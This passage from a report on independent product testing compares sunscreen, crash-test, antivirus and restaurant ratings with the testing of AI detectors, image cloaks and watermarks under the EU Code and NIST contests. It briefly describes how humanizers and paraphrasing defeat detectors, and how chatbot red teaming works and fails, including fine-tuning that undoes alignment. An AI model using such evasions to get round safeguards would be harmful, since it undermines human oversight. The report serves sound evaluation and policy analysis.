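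An artist with a suitable graphics card, or a friend who has one, can also test a cloaking tool by trying to imitate her own work. She would fine-tune an image generator on 20 of her originals and, separately, on cloaked versions of the same 20, then compare the imitations. She would keep everything on her own computer so that no company gets the originals. She needs both sets of imitations because a poor imitation from cloaked pictures may have nothing to do with the cloak. Hönig and colleagues found that protection looked strongest for artists whom the generator imitated badly even without a cloak.

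If the generator copies her style well from the originals and badly from the cloaked pictures, Glaze works for her style against that program. If it copies her style well from both, she can conclude more definitely that Glaze doesn't protect her. Most artists can't easily run this test. Glaze's makers found that many work mainly on phones and tablets and that few have powerful computers, and the tools have no feature that shows an artist how vulnerable her style is.

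If an artist tests her protected pictures at home and the protection holds, she knows only that it withstands the methods she tried. She can't run LightShed on her pictures, because she isn't a researcher, and she can't try methods that don't exist yet. She also can't tell whether her Nightshade pictures affected a company's model.

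## What independent testing has done for buyers in other fields

An artist who can't test a cloaking tool is in much the same position as someone putting on sunscreen. Sunscreen users can't see ultraviolet light, and if they burn, they may blame a missed patch or too much time outside instead of the sunscreen. Consumer groups, regulators and laboratories have tested sunscreens, cars, antivirus programs and restaurant kitchens for people who can't do it themselves, and some of that testing has worked much better than the rest.

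### What a lay buyer needs from a test

Suppose a head teacher finds a published test of EssayGuard. She can learn a lot from it without understanding the statistics, provided that it meets six conditions:

1. The tester has no stake in the result and gets the product the way a customer would. Otherwise the maker can send a special version.
2. The test material is fresh, and the maker has never seen it. A detector that has trained on the test essays will get them right and may still do badly on new ones.
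3. The tester counts both kinds of error, false alarms and misses.
4. If people will try to defeat the product, the tester tries too, and may change tactics after seeing how it responds.
5. The tester publishes the results under each product's name. The test of 22 deepfake detectors by Chandra and colleagues failed on this point.
6. The tester repeats the test, because products change and so do the things they are meant to stop.

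The fourth condition matters for products that people try to get around, as pupils do with detectors, but not for products like sunscreen.

### Twenty sunscreens in unmarked jars

CHOICE is an Australian consumer organisation that relies on its members for money and takes no advertising or sponsorship. In 2025 it paid for a test of 20 sunscreens labelled SPF 50 or 50+. SPF, or sun protection factor, is how many times more ultraviolet exposure skin can take before it burns, so an SPF 50 sunscreen lets through about 2 percent of the burning rays.

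According to CHOICE's *How we test sunscreen* (2025), staff bought the products in shops and online, as any customer would, and moved them into amber glass jars so that the laboratory didn't know the brands. The laboratory spread a measured amount on volunteers' skin, shone increasing doses of artificial sunlight on it, and looked for redness a day later. Each volunteer also wore a control sunscreen with a known SPF, which would have revealed a mistake in the procedure. The laboratory tested every product on five volunteers, then tested all but the two best performers on another five.

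Skin varies, so CHOICE passed any product that came within 20 percent of the required figure. A sunscreen labelled 50+ has to average at least 60, so 48 was enough. Even so, 16 of the 20 failed, according to CHOICE's *We tested the SPF claims of 20 sunscreens. 16 failed*. Eleven of those scored between 24 and 38, and four between 40 and 43. Most of the sunscreens that failed still gave good protection, since an SPF of 26 blocks about 96 percent of the burning rays. But Ultra Violette's Lean Screen scored 4, so it let a quarter of them through.

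CHOICE found that result so odd that it delayed publication and sent a different batch to a laboratory in Germany, which measured an SPF of 5. Ultra Violette objected that somebody had probably mixed up the samples. It also said it had sold the product for five years in 29 countries without one substantiated complaint of sunburn, and argued that it would have heard of hundreds if the results were right.

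The lack of complaints had reassured the company, but two months later it withdrew the sunscreen. By then, eight tests had given SPFs of 4, 10, 21, 26, 33, 60, 61 and 64. Customers had been using a sunscreen that may have done very little, but sunburn has so many other possible explanations that they were unlikely to blame the product.

Other makers had test reports that contradicted CHOICE's. Bondi Sands had results of 72.8 and 73.6 for two products that scored 32 and 26 in CHOICE's test. Both sides had used the same standard procedure, so the procedure couldn't explain the gap. The difference was that each side had picked and paid its own laboratory. Random variation can't easily explain it either, because it should have pushed about as many products above their labels as below.

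A certificate from an honest laboratory can still mislead buyers if the maker chooses which result to use. Three of Lean Screen's eight results would have qualified it for a 50+ label, although the average of all eight is 35. If every test had a three-in-eight chance of a qualifying result, a company that ran three tests would have about a 76 percent chance of getting at least one. There is no evidence that Ultra Violette chose its results this way, but a buyer who sees one good certificate can't tell how many tests the company ran to get it.

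Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), had relied on the makers' reports. After CHOICE published its results, the regulator investigated the laboratories too. The TGA's *Sunscreens using the same base formulation as Ultra Violette Lean Screen* describes "significant concerns" about Princeton Consumer Research, a British laboratory that many companies had used. CHOICE reported that the makers of eight products that failed its test had relied on the same laboratory. The regulator also learned that the manufacturer of Lean Screen had supplied the same base formula to other brands, and preliminary tests suggested the base was unlikely to have an SPF above 21. An inspection of the factory found nothing that could explain the low results.

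By March 2026, 19 other sunscreens with that base were off the Australian register and under recall, according to TGA's *Listed Medicine Compliance Reports* (2026). None were among the 20 that CHOICE tested. The small test therefore protected people who had never bought any of the products in it, because a regulator with legal powers followed up the results.

Consumer NZ, a similar group in New Zealand, has tested sunscreens repeatedly since 2017. News Wire's *Seven of ten sunscreens sold in New Zealand fail their SPF label* (2026) lists the results of each round.

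| Round | Sunscreens tested | Met their claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19 | 9 | 47 percent |
| 2018 | 9 | 2 | 22 percent |
| 2019 | 20 | 8 | 40 percent |
| 2021–22 | 21 | 8 | 38 percent |
| 2026 | 10 | 3 | 30 percent |

The rounds show no improvement, but they were small and covered different products, so they don't show that sunscreens got worse. One product, Marine Blue, scored 26.4 in 2019 and missed its SPF claim again in 2026. After years of campaigning by Consumer NZ, New Zealand made the sunscreen standard compulsory in 2022, with fines of up to $600,000. But the law doesn't state how often a company must retest, and Xinhua's *7 out of 10 sunscreens fail SPF label claims* (2026) reports that some companies had relied on test results several years old.

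The 2026 round also shows that a maker's assurance is of little use to buyers. The cosmetics company Natio told Consumer NZ that three accredited laboratories had confirmed its claims, but it declined to release their reports because they contained intellectual property. Buyers could not rely on price either, since the cheapest product in that round passed, while one of the most expensive, a Coola lotion labelled SPF 50, scored 14.

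Testing cost Consumer NZ about $7,000 a product, so it tested only ten. Australia is now trying to improve the manufacturers' tests instead. The TGA's *Improving the regulation of sunscreens in Australia* (2026) attributes some of the weak products to unreliable laboratories, many of which are overseas, unaccredited and beyond the regulator's reach. The regulator proposed stricter testing rules in October, according to Xinhua's *Australia moves to tighten sunscreen rules amid concerns over SPF claims* (2026). Accreditation would help, but a company could still test at several accredited laboratories and use the best result.

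### Crash tests and face recognition

Most drivers never find out how well their car would protect them in a serious crash. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes a rating for each model. Insurers have a stake in the result, but it is close to the driver's, because they pay out less when people aren't hurt.

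The institute reports that a driver of a car rated "good" in one of its frontal tests is 46 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver of one rated "poor". Careful drivers may prefer well-rated cars, so the car may not account for the whole gap. This comparison is still better evidence than most ratings have, because it links the score to deaths on real roads.

Car makers know the crash test in advance and can design for it. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began crashing cars so that only the front corner on the driver's side hit the barrier, and makers strengthened that corner. In 2016 it crashed the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles that had all earned a "good" rating on the driver's side, and only one did as well. The makers hadn't cheated, but passengers had less protection than the rating suggested. The institute then added a passenger-side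 test.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) avoids this problem by keeping its test material secret. It tests face recognition software, which compares photographs to decide whether they show the same person. Since 2017 it has accepted new programs from developers on a continuing basis. NIST runs each program on its own computers, using official photographs that the developers haven't seen, such as visa pictures and police mugshots, and publishes the results under the developers' names.

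Face recognition software can accept a stranger as a match or fail to recognise the right person. NIST sets every program's threshold to accept strangers at the same low rate, such as one in a million comparisons, then reports how often each program rejects the right person. Jabarian and Imas's policy cap for AI detectors works the same way.

Counting errors separately for each demographic group has also exposed faults that an overall score would hide. In 2019 NIST reported that many face recognition programs wrongly matched people from some groups 10 to 100 times as often as people from others. An airport that saw only the average error rate would not have known which travellers its software was more likely to misidentify.

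In 2014, the best face recognition programs failed to find the right person in a large collection of photos in about 4 percent of searches. By 2018, that had fallen to 0.2 percent. NIST credited the improvement to a new kind of neural network. Its tests probably helped buyers find the better programs, but they should not be credited with the technology.

NIST's face recognition testing has two gaps. The developer chooses which program to send, and NIST doesn't check that customers receive the same one. Also, most of the photographs show people who weren't trying to fool the software, so a program can do very well in the main test without being tested against a mask. NIST has to test for that kind of attack separately.

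### Grades in restaurant windows

A good rating system gives buyers accurate information about a product. It is much harder to find out whether fewer people are harmed as a result, as the history of restaurant hygiene grades shows.

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. County inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but customers hadn't seen the scores. Within a month the county voted for hygiene grades, and from January 1998 its inspectors gave each restaurant a grade card to display in the window.

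Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5 percent and reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent. Restaurants with an A also took in 5 percent more revenue than those with a B, whereas hygiene had made no difference to revenue before the cards. The fall in hospital admissions mattered most, because scores might have risen simply because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could drive customers away.

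Nearly 30 places, from New York City to South Korea, have adopted restaurant grades since then. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness as a reason in 61 percent of the public debates it identified.

Ho and his colleagues had also believed the Los Angeles result. They were planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades around Seattle and expected hospital admissions to fall by 20 percent. But admissions varied so erratically that even a drop of that size would be hard to detect. To find out why the drop had been so clear in Los Angeles, they collected many more years of hospital data, along with records of the illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law.

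The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit Southern California just before Los Angeles began grading restaurants. Contaminated eggs, mostly from one large ranch, seem to have been the main cause. Egg producers tightened their procedures, and cases fell throughout the region. Neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade its restaurants, had almost the same history of cases as Los Angeles.

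| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles (grades from 1998) | Orange County (no grades) |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which hadn't had the outbreak. When Ho and colleagues applied the same method to the other southern counties, they found an equally large apparent effect on food poisoning, although none of those counties had changed its grading. They also found that Jin and Leslie had wrongly assumed that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. Once they corrected for this and compared Los Angeles with its southern neighbours, the estimated effect of the grades almost disappeared.

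Jin and Leslie (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stood by their conclusion. They agreed that the fall in Los Angeles cases was clear only when compared with central and northern California, and insignificant when compared with the rest of the south. They suggested that the Los Angeles rules might have improved restaurants in nearby counties too. That is possible, but it doesn't explain why cases fell twice as fast in Orange County as in Los Angeles in 1998, or why cases were already falling before anyone had seen a grade.

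The re-analysis didn't affect the other two findings. Customers probably did respond to the cards, and restaurants got better scores. The grades may also have prevented some illness, but too little to show up in such erratic figures. It is often just as hard to tell whether a protection tool reduces harm. If a school buys EssayGuard and finds 20 percent fewer suspicious essays the next year, it needs to know whether the number also fell at schools without such a tool, and whether pupils have just learned to use a humanizer.

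How a rating is presented affects how buyers respond to it. The review site Yelp worked with San Francisco to post restaurants' hygiene scores online, and *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent compared with higher-scoring ones. A separate alert, shown only for restaurants with serious violations, reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that received an alert also became less likely to get a second one.

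Rated businesses can sometimes improve their ratings without improving anything else. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies public disclosure rules, cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. Ho and colleagues mention a study that concluded public report cards on heart surgery had done more harm than good because of how hospitals selected patients. A maker of AI detectors could similarly improve its rating by declining to judge difficult texts, unless the tester counts every refusal.

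### Seals that firms pay for and labels they write themselves

Inspections were mandatory for restaurants in Los Angeles, but websites applied voluntarily for a privacy seal from TRUSTe and paid for it. The seal was a trust mark, certifying to visitors that the site met a standard for handling personal information.

In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman checked more than 500,000 popular websites against SiteAdvisor's safety ratings. He found that 5.4 percent of the sites with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the others. A visitor choosing between a site with the seal and one without it would therefore have been slightly safer picking the one without it.

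Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* argues that the certifier did too little checking, so the seal appealed most to sites that had a reason to look more honest than they were, rather than making sites worse. An unknown site that plans to misuse its visitors' details gains much more from a seal than a well-known shop does. This is the problem in Akerlof's market for lemons, which certificates were supposed to solve. Edelman found that a competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and didn't show the same pattern.

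TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study, saying that an average of 12 percent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every site that earned one had to make changes first. Both claims could be true even if Edelman's numbers are right, because a process can improve every site that applies even when those sites were worse than others to begin with. TRUSTe's standard was also about telling users what a site did with their data and giving them a choice, which isn't the same as being safe. Edelman disclosed that he served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. That is a reason for someone else to repeat the comparison, but it doesn't obviously explain a twofold difference.

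TRUSTe had a stake in the result, because it lost a customer whenever it refused a seal. In 2014 the FTC also alleged that the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly re-checks of sites it had promised, and TRUSTe settled.

The privacy labels in Apple's App Store involve even less checking. Since December 2020, app developers have had to declare what data they collect, and Apple displays their answers in a panel that looks like a nutrition label, with a note that Apple hasn't verified them. A few weeks after the labels appeared, a Washington Post columnist checked about two dozen apps and found more than a dozen labels that were misleading or wrong. The labels repeat developers' claims without any testing, but they look official, so a user who doesn't read the note has reason to think that Apple checked them.

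### Antivirus firms and their special versions

Antivirus testing is the closest of these examples to AI protection, because the people who write malicious software are always looking for ways past the products. The laboratories AV-TEST in Germany, AV-Comparatives in Austria and Virus Bulletin in Britain have tested these products for years. In mid-2015 AV-TEST spent two months testing 22 products for home users (*Product Review and Certification Report*, 2015). It used the latest public versions at default settings and let them update themselves during the test.

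The laboratories publish results for named products and count both missed threats and false alarms. AV-TEST has awarded up to six points each for protection, for performance (how little the product slows the computer) and for usability, which includes false alarms. A product needs 10 of the 18 points for AV-TEST's seal of approval, so it could earn the seal with only two points for protection if it got four in each of the other categories. Buyers can learn much more about protection from the protection score than from the seal on the box.

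In 2015 the three laboratories jointly accused the Chinese company Qihoo 360 of sending them a special version of its antivirus program. The program contained several detection engines. Every copy submitted for testing had an engine licensed from the Romanian firm Bitdefender switched on and Qihoo's own engine switched off, according to Cluley's *Revealed*. Ordinary customers got the opposite by default. The laboratories said the default settings would give customers "a considerably lower level of protection" and make false alarms more likely, as The Register's *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine* (2015) reported. The laboratories withdrew all of Qihoo's certifications for the year.

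Qihoo denied sending the laboratories a different version from the one it gave customers, and it stopped taking part in their tests, according to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. The laboratories had looked beyond the copies Qihoo sent them, and some versions with the Bitdefender engine were on what seemed to be public pages of the company's website. A tester who wants the customer's version may therefore have to get it from a customer.

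Tencent, another Chinese company, optimised its public versions for the tests, so testers would not have caught it by buying the product in a shop. The changes improved its scores in AV-TEST's performance tests but gave ordinary users little benefit and could even have weakened their protection, according to a statement quoted in Cluley's *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests*. When the testers renamed their testing tools, the program no longer recognised the test and its performance fell significantly, as iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* reported.

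Qihoo broke the condition that the tester gets the customer's product, and Tencent broke the condition that the maker doesn't know the test material. The two cases are some of the best evidence that antivirus ratings influence sales, since neither company would have had much reason to chase a score that buyers ignored. The laboratories earn money from the makers they test, so they were never fully independent. Even so, they publicly penalised both of these large companies, and lost Qihoo as a participant.

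### Where an opponent adapts

Judging by these cases, the most important conditions are that the tester gets the product without the maker's help and that the maker doesn't choose who publishes the result. The same sunscreens passed and failed the same procedure, depending largely on who commissioned the test. Naming products also matters, although New Zealand's record suggests that publicity does little unless someone has the power and the will to withdraw a bad product.

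Testers can apply these conditions fairly easily to AI detectors and image cloaks, because anyone can subscribe to a text detector under an ordinary name or download Glaze. They can't yet apply them to Claude's text watermark, because most people don't have access to its detector, and opt-outs are even harder to test.

Sunscreen results stay valid as long as the formula and manufacturing don't change, but a text detector's results can go out of date as soon as a new chatbot appears. The $7,000 that Consumer NZ spends on testing a product every few years would therefore have to become a running cost. Antivirus laboratories accept that cost and test continuously. But they test with viruses that have already been released, and a criminal who buys the antivirus program can adjust a new virus until it gets through. A laboratory that tests text detectors on this month's chatbots will miss the same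 problem unless it also hires someone to rewrite the essays until they pass.

Testing with such an opponent is hard to standardise. A solar lamp exposes every sunscreen to the same light, but a skilled attacker may spend a week on one cloak and an afternoon on the next, so the top-ranked cloak may be the one attacked with the least effort. CHOICE's control sunscreen suggests a partial remedy. A tester could first ask the attacker to defeat an old cloak that others have already broken. If the attacker can't, their failure against the new cloak is very weak evidence that it works.

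Publishing the results also carries a risk that sunscreen testers don't face, because a detailed account of how a cloak failed helps copyists as well as artists. Testers can reduce it by publishing the cloak's name and failure rate and sharing the method only with its makers and other researchers, but outsiders then have to take more of the result on trust.

Timing may be the hardest part to copy. CHOICE tested products already in the shops, and its results were still useful because people could throw away the bottle and buy a different one. An artist can't recall the cloaked pictures strangers have already saved, so she needs the test to come before the tool's release.

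## Who tests AI protections today

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for AI-generated content promise to test one kind of protection before release, the marks on what their AI systems produce. A similar promise for cloaking tools would help illustrators. But the companies run the tests on marks themselves and don't have to publish the results.

### Who wrote the Code and who signed it

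Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of generative AI to mark their output in a form that software can read. The marks must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", where "interoperable" means that different companies' marks and detectors work together. The Code sets out how a company can meet that standard.

Six independent experts led the drafting of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, with three rounds of consultation, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page of the same title. The Code was published on 10 June 2026. A month later the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, judged it an adequate way to show compliance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board adopted Code of Practice* (2026). The European Commission (2026) lists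 95 signatories to the part for AI makers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code of practice, but the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that companies that don't sign must show national authorities that their own measures are good enough, and may get more requests for information. The legal duties have applied to new AI systems since 2 August and to older ones since 2 December.

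### Two layers of marks and a free detector

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues) is based on the view that no single marking technique is good enough for most content that people share online. Signatories therefore have to mark pictures, sound, video and documents such as PDFs with both a digitally signed note and a hidden watermark. A screenshot of an AI picture loses the note but should keep the watermark. The watermark is much less help against someone who sets out to remove both marks.

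Text that people can copy and paste can't carry a signed note, so it gets only the watermark. Very short text is exempt, but companies must mark anything longer than 200 tokens. The drafters accept that the watermark may be less reliable at that length than in very long text, and Nemecek and colleagues' detector missed most marked 200-token passages.

Signatories must also provide a free detector for every mark they use. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of requests, if the detector is expensive to run. The detector must show whether a result comes from a signed note or a watermark, which is useful because a valid signature is much stronger evidence. Users can ask for a signed record of the result that identifies the content they submitted. The company must delete that content immediately after the check.

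Under the Code, if the general public may see a system's output, they must also be able to use its detector. The Code makes an exception for text watermarks, because an unreliable result could mislead people. For these, a company may limit access to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools. The exception covers the kind of restriction that Anthropic places on Claude's text detector. It is meant to last only until more reliable methods become standard, but the Code sets no end date.

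By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it easier to find the right detector. For example, they can add a readable signpost to the content that points to the correct detector, or run a shared service that checks for several companies' marks. An editor with a suspicious picture would then not have to guess which company's detector to try.

### "Effective" without a number

The Code counts marks and detectors as effective when people can access and understand the results. It sets no numerical measure for this, though companies may choose to ask a panel of users what they think a result means. Signatories don't have to measure whether a mark is effective in the ordinary sense of reducing some harm, for example by lowering the number of people a fake photograph deceives.

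Whether users understand a detector's results still matters, since many people in Pennycook's experiments misread a missing label. But a clear detector could still be wrong most of the time. A tool that displayed the message "We found no mark, which doesn't prove that a person made this" would pass the test of clarity even if it missed nine out of ten marked pictures.

Bontcheva and colleagues cover errors under a separate heading, reliability. Companies must show "low error rates" on a range of material, including content from elsewhere, and as far as possible they must use material that wasn't used to develop the system. But the drafters don't set a maximum error rate. One company might wrongly flag 1 unmarked text in 1,000 and miss 60 percent of marked ones, while another wrongly flags 1 in 50 and misses 20 percent. Both could call their rates low, and an outsider couldn't compare them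 if the companies had tested on different texts.

The glossary explains an error rate as the chance that a detector misclassifies content as AI-generated, which, read literally, covers only false positives. The main text also requires companies to check how well the detector finds marks that are present, so anyone quoting a signatory's "error rate" should ask which kind of error it measures.

The demands for robustness look strict, since the marks should survive screenshots, compression, cropping, printing and scanning, and paraphrasing, which the drafters class as a typical change, not an attack. Yet paraphrasing defeated nearly all the SynthID marks in Tamim and Khan's test. A company that tests honestly may well have to report a failure or argue, as the Code allows, that nothing better is technically feasible.

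Companies must also test against deliberate attacks, but they choose which attacks are plausible and judge the results themselves.

Under Measure 4.2, signatories test before release and regularly afterwards, in conditions like those of real use. Until recognised benchmarks exist (shared tests that everyone runs the same way), they use "internal benchmarks and industry best practices". They may bring in independent experts but don't have to. Authorities can ask for documents and for access to the marks and detectors, subject to trade secrecy. This part of the Code doesn't require companies to publish their error rates.

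The drafters left out numerical targets because nobody had an agreed test in June 2026, and a fixed target might have been impossible for text and too easy for pictures. A company could also meet a target by testing on easy material. The Commission's AI Office can endorse a benchmark later without rewriting the Code, which it will review at least every two years in any case. But the office is to consult a task force that includes the signatories, so the companies will have a say in designing the test they have to pass.

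### A test that outsiders could run

The most useful clause for a buyer may be the one that requires signatories to let independent researchers, schools, news media and civil society organisations use their detectors for free, with no limit on the number of requests. A consumer group could therefore test watermarks roughly as CHOICE tested sunscreen.

A testing group might open ordinary accounts with five image generators, make 1,000 pictures with each, and add 3,000 photographs from before such generators existed. It would check everything with the companies' own detectors, then repeat the check after sending the pictures through a messaging app and again after running them through a removal program. If a detector flagged none of the 3,000 photographs, its false positive rate would probably be below 0.1 percent. The group would publish the misses and false alarms under each company's name.

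This test would come after release, and the experts' access to text detectors is "subject to appropriate access controls and safeguards". The Code doesn't address whether a company could require testers to keep results private. This matters because contracts prevented Chandra and colleagues from naming the deepfake detectors they tested.

### NIST's contests for AI detectors

NIST, which runs the face recognition tests, has begun to test AI detectors too. *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which generator teams built systems to summarise news articles in up to 250 words, and detector teams tried to tell those summaries from human ones. Although 172 organisations registered, only 11 detector teams and 6 generator teams took part.

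The contest met several of the conditions for an informative test. NIST knew who or what had written each summary, counted both kinds of error, and ran three rounds so that each side could adapt to the other. Some detectors caught almost every generator's summaries, but some generators fooled most detectors.

A school choosing a detector can't use these results, because the report identifies teams only by codes such as 6655b. Even if the report named the teams, the school would need to know which version a team was selling, if any, because one team's entries could perform very differently. In the opening round, one of 6655b's entries separated AI summaries from human ones almost perfectly, while another gave every summary a score of about zero, which means "human", and did no better than guessing.

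NIST's main measure was AUC, which shows how well a detector ranks AI texts above human ones. A detector that gives every AI summary a score of 0.9 and every human summary 0.7 has a perfect AUC of 1, but anyone who treats a score above 0.5 as "AI" will wrongly accuse every human writer. Iyer and colleagues warn about this and separately report how far each detector's scores for human texts are from zero.

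They also measure how much AI text a detector catches when it is allowed to wrongly flag 10 percent of human texts. That is twenty times the 0.5 percent cap that Jabarian and Imas used as an example. At 10 percent, half of the flagged pupils in the imaginary school were innocent. The pilot could not have checked a much stricter cap, because its largest test set had 1,503 AI summaries and only 180 human ones. Even a detector that flagged none of those 180 could still wrongly flag up to about 1.7 percent of human texts in general.

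Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors generally improved from round to round. That may be right, but each round used different texts, and only six of the eleven teams remained in the last one. If the weaker teams dropped out, the average would have risen even if no team had improved. The pilot also excluded text that people and AI wrote together, the case schools argue about most.

The rules for the next contest fix some of these problems. Under NIST's plan (2026), teams submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers on texts the teams never see. The report will name the teams. Teams may not advertise how they placed, which prevents them from quoting a single good result, as happened before, but buyers will have to find the report themselves.

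NIST's testing has other gaps. Its participation rules require entrants to own the software or have the owner's permission, so the maker of a bad detector can choose not to enter. CHOICE didn't need anyone's permission to buy the sunscreens it tested. NIST also runs most entries offline, so a firm that sells its detector as an online service would have to package a version for the contest, and that version might differ from the one customers use.

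The schedule has slipped too. NIST planned to start the scored rounds in July 2026, but it later moved the trial runs to September, and the programme's home page now gives October as the launch date. The page also lists a new contest for image watermarks, with contests for AI-made images and sound to follow. For now, the results posted there are from the pilot, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as the comparison systems.

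### Britain's tests of deepfake detectors

The UK government has concentrated on deepfakes. In 2024, its Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE) hosted a detection challenge with a test collection of more than two million items, and teams from several sectors took part (ACE, *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge showcase*, 2024). In October 2025, techUK's *Join the Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026!* (2025) invited anyone with an accurate, fast and reliable tool to enter the next challenge, so, as with NIST, makers volunteer their tools for testing.

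The bigger project is a framework for evaluating detection tools. The Home Office runs it with other departments, ACE and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. According to the UK government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes*, the testers use problems people face, such as impersonation, fraud and sexual images made without consent. This is much better than testing on academic datasets.

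Microsoft hosted a related event where more than 350 people, including police officers and members of allied countries' intelligence communities, worked under time pressure to separate real media from fake. Unlike an accuracy figure, this kind of test can show whether a detector helps a police officer in a hurry. Microsoft makes generative AI, so it has more of a stake in the outcome than a university would.

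The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, published in February 2026, presents the framework as a way to improve what the government and law enforcement know. It names no products and gives no error rates. Once the work is complete, the results are supposed to set standards for industry. Those standards would help a bank choose a tool to catch cloned voices, but a list of the tools that met them would help much more.

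### University contests, and who gets tested

Researchers also run contests, some of which include attacks on the tools being tested. PAN, a long-running series of contests in text forensics, held a *Text Watermarking* contest in 2026 that asked entrants to put a watermark into political speeches. The organisers attacked the marked speeches, then checked whether the entrants' detectors could still find the mark. PAN scores detection by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of marked texts that a detector finds and the share of unmarked texts that it clears. A detector that always gives the same answer gets 50 percent. PAN also compares the marked speech with the original, so that nobody can win with a watermark that ruins the text.

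JPEG Trust runs a similar contest in which each program must hide a string of 100 random bits in an image. The organisers come from universities in Britain, Switzerland, Australia and Belgium, according to IEEE ICIP. They ask the top three teams for their model files to check that the results are reproducible. Both contests are good tests of methods, but an editor can't use them to judge whether Claude's watermark works, because entrants in PAN's contest mark existing speeches, whereas Claude's mark is added as Claude generates each word.

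| Test | Who decides what gets tested | Does anyone try to defeat the tool? | What a buyer can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tests under the EU Code | The company tests its own marks | Yes, with attacks that the company chooses | Nothing, unless the company publishes |
| NIST pilot, 2024 | Teams that volunteer | Yes, generator teams try to pass as human | How widely detectors differ, without names |
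| NIST text contest, 2026 | Teams that volunteer | Yes, as in the pilot | Results by team name, once NIST reports |
| UK deepfake framework | The government, with makers invited to its challenges | Not stated | No product results so far |
| PAN watermark contest, 2026 | Research teams that enter | Yes, the organisers attack the text | Which methods hold up, not which products |
| University studies of detectors on sale | The researchers | Sometimes, with a humanizer | Error rates for named products |

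A school can use only the last row today, because Jabarian and Imas, and Karr and colleagues, published scores for named products. Journalists and consumer groups have run similar tests of label removers and data-removal services as ordinary customers.

These tests are mostly small and happen only when somebody has the time and money, and no one is obliged to repeat them when a new chatbot comes out. NIST and the UK government could afford to repeat theirs. A testing program that had a government's budget and regularity, and bought products the way a consumer group does, would meet nearly all the conditions for an informative test, but no government has set one up for AI protections.

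### Why officials accept safety assurances

AI developers also make claims about whole models, such as that a chatbot won't help anyone build a weapon. The developer holds most of the evidence a policymaker would need to judge such a claim.

The claims usually rest on two procedures, alignment and red teaming. Alignment means training a model to respond as people want it to. In the common method, people compare answers, a second model learns from their choices how to score new answers, and the chatbot is trained to score well. In red teaming, testers try to make the model misbehave so that the developer can fix the problems they find.

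Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that these procedures can't deliver the guarantees policymakers ask for. People give incomplete and inconsistent feedback, and a model trained on it may learn the wrong thing. Testing can't make up for this, because a general-purpose chatbot can receive far more kinds of requests than anyone could try.

Spelda and Stritecky compare testing AI protections to testing software. A program that makes 30 yes-or-no decisions in a row can run in about a billion ways, and most programs make many more than 30. Testers can check only a sample of these paths and must assume that the rest behave like the sample. There is less reason to assume this with a chatbot, because people who want to misuse it look for the requests the testers missed. The model may also change after testing. Spelda and Stritecky cite research in which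 fewer than 100 extra training examples undid a model's alignment.

Spelda and Stritecky think companies' routines explain why claims about AI safety are so widely accepted even if the tools can't guarantee it. Companies admit that their methods have gaps, announce research programmes to close them, and carry out visible procedures in the meantime. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave red teaming an official role, which ended when President Trump's administration rescinded the order in January 2025. By then, in their view, the companies' practices had changed what officials pictured when they thought of AI safety. They also cite Feffer and colleagues, who warn that red teaming can become security theater because there is no agreement on who the testers should be, what they should look for or how much the company should report.

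The paper's argument about guarantees is stronger than its explanation of why officials were persuaded, which is an interpretation of public documents without interviews or other new data. Officials may have known the limits of red teaming and accepted it as the best evidence available. A test that guarantees nothing can still be worth running. Crash tests don't guarantee that anyone will survive, but drivers of better-rated cars die less often. Red teaming is also useful when it finds a dangerous fault before release, even if it misses others.

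The statement "we red-teamed the model" is weak evidence, mainly because it leaves out details a policymaker would want, such as what the testers were trying to make the model do, how long they had, whether they could get round the safeguards, and what the company changed as a result. Spelda and Stritecky suggest that developers could train small, specialised models alongside the large general ones. If a model only matches job candidates to vacancies, for example, a labour regulator can understand what it is supposed to do, and testers can cover much more of what it might get wrong.

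### How much an audit has checked

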